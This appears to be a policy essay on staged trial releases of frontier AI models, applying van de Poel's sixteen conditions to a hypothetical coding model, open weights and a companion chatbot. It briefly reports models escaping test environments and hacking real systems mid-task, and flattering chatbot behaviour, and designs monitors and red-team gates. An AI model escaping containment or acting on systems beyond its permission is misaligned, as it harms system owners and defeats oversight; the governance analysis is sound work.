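The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. Gans recommends policies to ensure that the necessary learning happens while a society waits. Anthropic's pause on new general releases is at least meant to improve its filters. Delaying a model that finds software flaws gives maintainers time to fix them before an equally capable open model appears, but only if the maintainers can keep up with the reports.

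## What would a defensible trial release of a frontier model look like?

A developer that decides not to wait needs rules for exposing people to its model responsibly. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed general rules for this in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental if people have used it too little to judge its benefits and risks from experience. A company that introduces such a technology is experimenting on society whether it means to or not, so he thinks it should run the experiment deliberately.

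Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology when it is new, but by the time they know what it will do to them, they depend on it too much to change it easily. Van de Poel would introduce the technology gradually and keep it easy to change, whereas most responses to the dilemma try to predict the effects sooner.

### Sixteen conditions

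Van de Poel began with three codes of research ethics: the Nuremberg Code (written in response to Nazi experiments on people), the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule. He labelled each article with the principle it served, whether avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's choices or justice. A few articles needed a fifth label, responsibility, because they say who has a particular duty. He then grouped similar rules and adapted them to technology. For example, medical codes require qualified experimenters, but a new technology has no single experimenter, so he asks for a clear division of responsibilities.

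He replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body, partly because the information people would need in order to consent may not exist yet. He also drops the medical rule that benefits must outweigh risks, since nobody can calculate either for an experimental technology, and requires only that some social benefit can be expected. This weaker requirement avoids the difficulty that defenders of Durham's risk-scoring tool faced, but it also removes a limit on harm. Almost any capable model can be expected to do some good, so a trial still has to pass the last of the four proportionality questions.

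The table compares his conditions with the 2018 police proposal and its ALGO-CARE checklist, with drug trials, and with the British, European and Utah sandboxes as a group. It covers the rules as written, and practice sometimes fell short of them. For sandboxes, "partly" usually means that only some of them have the rule.

| Condition | Police | Drug trials | Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other ways of learning come first | Partly | Yes | Partly |
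| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Able and willing to stop or adapt | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Risks contained | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Gradual scaling up | No | Yes | Partly |
| 6. Flexible, with no lock-in | Partly | No | Partly |
| 7. Society can still cope with surprises | No | No | No |
| 8. Some social benefit expected | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Partly | Yes | Yes |
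| 10. People exposed are informed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11. Democratic approval | No | Partly | Yes |
| 12. People exposed can influence the trial | No | No | No |
| 13. They can withdraw | No | Yes | Partly |
| 14. Vulnerable people protected | No | Yes | Partly |
| 15. Risks and benefits shared fairly | Partly | Yes | No |
| 16. Harm reversed or compensated | No | Partly | Yes |

Drug trials do best, which is unsurprising because the conditions came from them. None of the schemes includes a check on whether society could cope with unexpected failures. Such a check matters for frontier models. For example, volunteers could not keep up with Anthropic's reports of software flaws.

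### Is it really an experiment?

Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, argues that introducing a technology is not an experiment in the scientific sense, where the scientist stands outside the thing being studied and controls it. Nobody has that position with a power grid or a transport system, because its operators, customers and laws are all part of it, and some of the operators and customers will try to change it. Stopping the experiment may not restore the original situation. If the developer keeps redesigning the product during the experiment, it also becomes unclear which version the results apply to.

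Kroes is right about this, but a developer can deal with part of the problem by keeping the product the same during each stage. The developer controls a hosted model far better than anyone controls a power grid, though it does not control the model's users.

The philosopher Martin Peterson had a different objection. According to van de Poel's reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), Peterson worried that talk of experiments would replace the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable. Peterson's *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) criticised three possible reasons for adopting the idea. His original worry is fair, because a company could run an excellent trial of something it should never have built. But a regulator can decide whether a particular trial is acceptable even when nobody knows enough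 about what the model does to judge the model itself.

Van de Poel says his list is not a checklist, and that strong enough reasons can override any condition. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a summary of his article, asks which conditions are then essential, and expresses doubt that such a framework could work for digital products, which society has mostly left to the market. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, including van de Poel, 2025) states that nobody had yet turned the conditions into practical procedures, and does so for AI in schools. Researchers would move from small controlled tests to field experiments, and this progression would be compulsory for software that takes over oversight from the teacher.

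### A coding model, taken through the four questions

This case is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. A developer has trained a model and runs it only on its own computers. The model writes software better than the previous model and can work on a customer's systems by itself. In isolated tests it found security flaws and sometimes wrote working attacks, but the testers disagreed about how much it would help a criminal.

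A trial needs a more specific question than "How dangerous is the model?", which no result would settle. The developer has to decide whether to open the model to everyone, so it asks what share of users would be involved in a breach. A breach means that the model gives someone working help to attack a system they have no permission to touch, or breaks into such a system on its own. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that over the summer several companies' models escaped from test environments, and that some hacked real systems while pursuing a task.

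A developer can use a limited release to learn how often the model oversteps when thousands of programmers connect it to their own tools, and how often they misuse it with methods they already know, but only if it picks ordinary applicants at random. It can't learn this from 20 approved companies, as in the GPT-5.6 preview. Even with random selection, it will learn nothing about jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

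Before exposing the public to the model, the developer should hire attackers to test the safeguards, try the model on isolated networks, and replay old conversations to see how often the safeguards block harmless requests. A trial on customers is justified only to learn what these tests cannot show, which is how the model behaves with customers' real files and instructions, on tasks that nobody gave the old model because it could not do them.

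The last question is whether people could bear the worst plausible harm. Suppose outside assessors think the worst breach during the trial would shut down a company's network for weeks and cost $300 million. That would be a serious loss, but an insurer could cover it. Suppose instead they think an amateur could use the model to disable every hospital in a region. Patients might die, and money would not make up for that. The trial should then not go ahead at any size, because a single user could cause the harm.

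### The protocol

Suppose the assessors reach the milder conclusion. The trial then has four stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Length | What opens the next gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 hired teams of attackers | 3 weeks | No team gets past the safeguards, even partly |
| 2 | 300 customers | 2 weeks | No breach, and monitors catch at least 190 of 200 planted attempts at misuse |
| 3 | 10,000 customers | 4 weeks | No breach, and customers finish at least 10% more tasks than a comparison group |
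| 4 | 100,000 customers | 4 weeks | No breach; the final decision follows |

The first stage uses attackers because they produce evidence about misuse faster than customers do. If one in ten comparable teams could get past the safeguards, the chance that all 30 teams would fail is only about 4%. Partial success counts against the model, to prevent later disputes over how to interpret it.

The second stage mainly tests the monitors, because every later count depends on them. Evaluators hide 200 misuse attempts, aimed at dummy systems, among customers' sessions. If the monitors catch 190 of them, their detection rate for attempts like these is very probably above 90%.

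The third and fourth stages count users rather than sessions, because one determined person may account for hundreds of sessions. Assuming monitors miss a tenth of breaches, the rule of three means that a third stage with no detected breaches rules out a rate above one user in 3,000, and a fourth stage with none rules out a rate above one in 30,000. If 50 million people later used the model, nearly 1,700 of them could still be involved in breaches. A clean result therefore permits a general release but doesn't require one. Whoever decides has to consider how much harm those breaches could do, and might order a further trial with a million users.

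For the third stage, the developer draws 10,000 customers at random from 20,000 applicants, and the rest keep the old model. Without this comparison, nobody could measure the new model's benefit and weigh it against the risk. The figure of 10% is a matter of judgement. A small improvement gives people little reason to accept added risk.

The remaining rules apply throughout:

- One confirmed breach suspends the model for all customers within an hour. The developer may fix the cause and repeat that stage, but only once in the whole trial. If the fix did nothing, a model with a breach rate of one user in 30,000 would have almost a 10% chance of passing the fourth stage in two attempts, compared with 5% in one.
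- The developer may not change the model, its instructions or its filters during a stage. An urgent change uses up the one repeat. This answers Kroes's worry about learning from a product that keeps changing.
- Customers prove their identity, and the model may act only on systems they have shown they control. These limits stay after general release, because the evidence would not apply to a model without them.
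- Customers' access expires 20 weeks after the trial begins, unless a general release has been approved. The stages take 13 weeks, and the rest leaves room for one repeated stage and three weeks of review. A much longer trial would study an outdated product.
- A board of five decides whether to open each gate and whether to approve general release. A public regulator appoints two security specialists, a statistician, a lawyer and someone from a hospital that isn't in the trial. The developer can stop the trial at any time but cannot widen it, because it profits from going ahead. The hospital's place gives bystanders some of the influence that the older schemes deny them.
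- The developer publishes the protocol before the first stage and the counts within 14 days of the end of each stage, including failures. Outsiders can then check that nobody moved the thresholds. Details of successful attacks stay secret until the developer has fixed the weakness.
- The developer carries $500 million of insurance, which pays outsiders for losses from a breach without their having to prove carelessness. It also keeps sealed records for a year so that investigators can trace an attack.

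The insurance rule is stricter than the general standard favored by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. That standard may be right for ordinary products, but in a trial even a careful developer exposes bystanders to danger partly in order to learn, and the bystanders should not have to bear any resulting losses.

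### What if the developer released the weights?

If the developer published the same model's weights, it could not use the release to answer the same question. People would run the model on their own computers, where the developer has no monitors, so it would not know how many sessions there had been, let alone how many breaches.

Releasing the weights in stages also fails. If the first stage sends them to 300 people and any one of them can post a copy online, the developer cannot keep the trial small, and neither the stopping rule nor the expiry date would affect the copies. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article about biofuels, observes that calling something an experiment suggests that people can cancel or adjust it, and publishing weights is not an experiment by that standard.

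A defensible trial would keep only the first stage, make it more demanding, and finish it before release. The attackers would have the weights themselves at a secure site, and could remove the filters and retrain the model. A second group would try the same attacks with the best model that anyone can already download. If the first group did no better, publishing the new weights would add little danger, and a regulator might reasonably allow it. If the first group did much better, no limited release could make the decision to publish safer.

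### What if it were a companion for the public?

Now suppose the hosted model is a companion chatbot, which people talk to every day as they would to a friend. The danger is mostly to its users. They may grow dependent on it and withdraw from other people, or it may encourage someone in despair to harm themselves.

The case for a live trial is stronger for the companion chatbot than for the coding model. The developer can use old conversations to check what the chatbot says to someone in a crisis, but not to learn what six months of daily companionship does to a person. Consent also protects people better in this trial, because those most at risk can refuse to join, though this protection weakens as users grow attached and find it harder to leave.

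The developer would have to change the trial's size and length, perhaps recruiting 4,000 adults for six months instead of 100,000 people for four weeks. Half of the adults, chosen at random, would get the companion, and the others an ordinary chatbot. Researchers would measure loneliness, time spent with other people and mental health crises. They would not rely on user ratings, because users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. With 2,000 people in each group, researchers would almost certainly notice if crises rose from 2% to 4%, but if the rate rose from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, they would probably see no cases at all.

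Shutting the chatbot down suddenly could hurt people who had come to rely on it. If the companion group did clearly worse, the board would immediately stop new people from joining and phase out the service for existing users over a month, with human counsellors available. The board would have to shut the service down immediately only if continuing were more dangerous than a sudden stop, for instance because the chatbot was encouraging suicide.

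The trial would exclude children and people who had recently been through a crisis. This protects them, but it also means the trial would not measure how the model affects them. The developer would have to keep excluding them after launch or run a separate trial with more supervision. If the developer's age checks don't work, a good result for adults is not enough to justify opening the service to the public.

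### Would a developer keep to its own gate?

The strongest practical objection is that a developer under competitive pressure will not honour a gate. Suppose a rival launches an equally good model in the third week of the fourth stage, just after the monitors have found a breach. The developer can wait another four weeks and lose customers, or decide that the breach was not serious.

Amodei warned in his September essay that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

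There is some evidence, though, that investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic announced its November pause on general releases eleven days after first selling shares to the public, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped on the news. Amodei also argues in the November essay that good practices spread because rivals copy whatever attracts the best recruits.

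But a company that has just chosen to pause hasn't yet faced the harder decision of whether to keep waiting while a competitor takes its customers. CyberScoop reports that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not hold back alone while competitors moved ahead. A release gate that holds only while rivals also wait will fail under competitive pressure, when it is most needed.

September's voluntary White House accord does not solve this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

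A binding rule would help honest developers most, because their rivals would have to wait too. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a law that blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Under such a law, a regulator could make the board's decision a condition of release. The regulator would still have to publish its rules and hear appeals, or developers would again face secret criteria, as they did in 2026.

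The penalty has to be larger than the gain from cheating. Suppose that launching four weeks early would earn a developer $300 million, and that the regulator has an 80% chance of finding out. A fine below $375 million would be worth risking. Evaluators inside the company make detection more likely, so a smaller fine would be enough. A regulator could also require the developer to deposit the amount of the fine before the trial, which avoids years of litigation over collecting it.

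Courts and insurers could help even without a new law. A developer that ignored its own published stopping rule would have trouble persuading a judge that it had taken reasonable care, and an insurer could refuse to cover a release that skipped a gate. Without that cover, the developer could have to pay victims itself, which would give its directors a strong reason to wait. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think that complying with regulation should not protect a company from victims' claims, but that liability is not enough by itself. Lawsuits come after the harm, and the worst harm could exceed what any company can pay.

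None of this binds a developer in another country. Mowshowitz reports, and agrees with, Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That argument weakens as the lead shrinks.

Heavy penalties for breaking a gate also give developers a reason to want one they are sure to pass, such as a preview for 20 friendly companies in which nobody looks hard for breaches. The regulator therefore has to approve each gate's numerical requirements before the first customer gets access, and set the same minimums for every developer.
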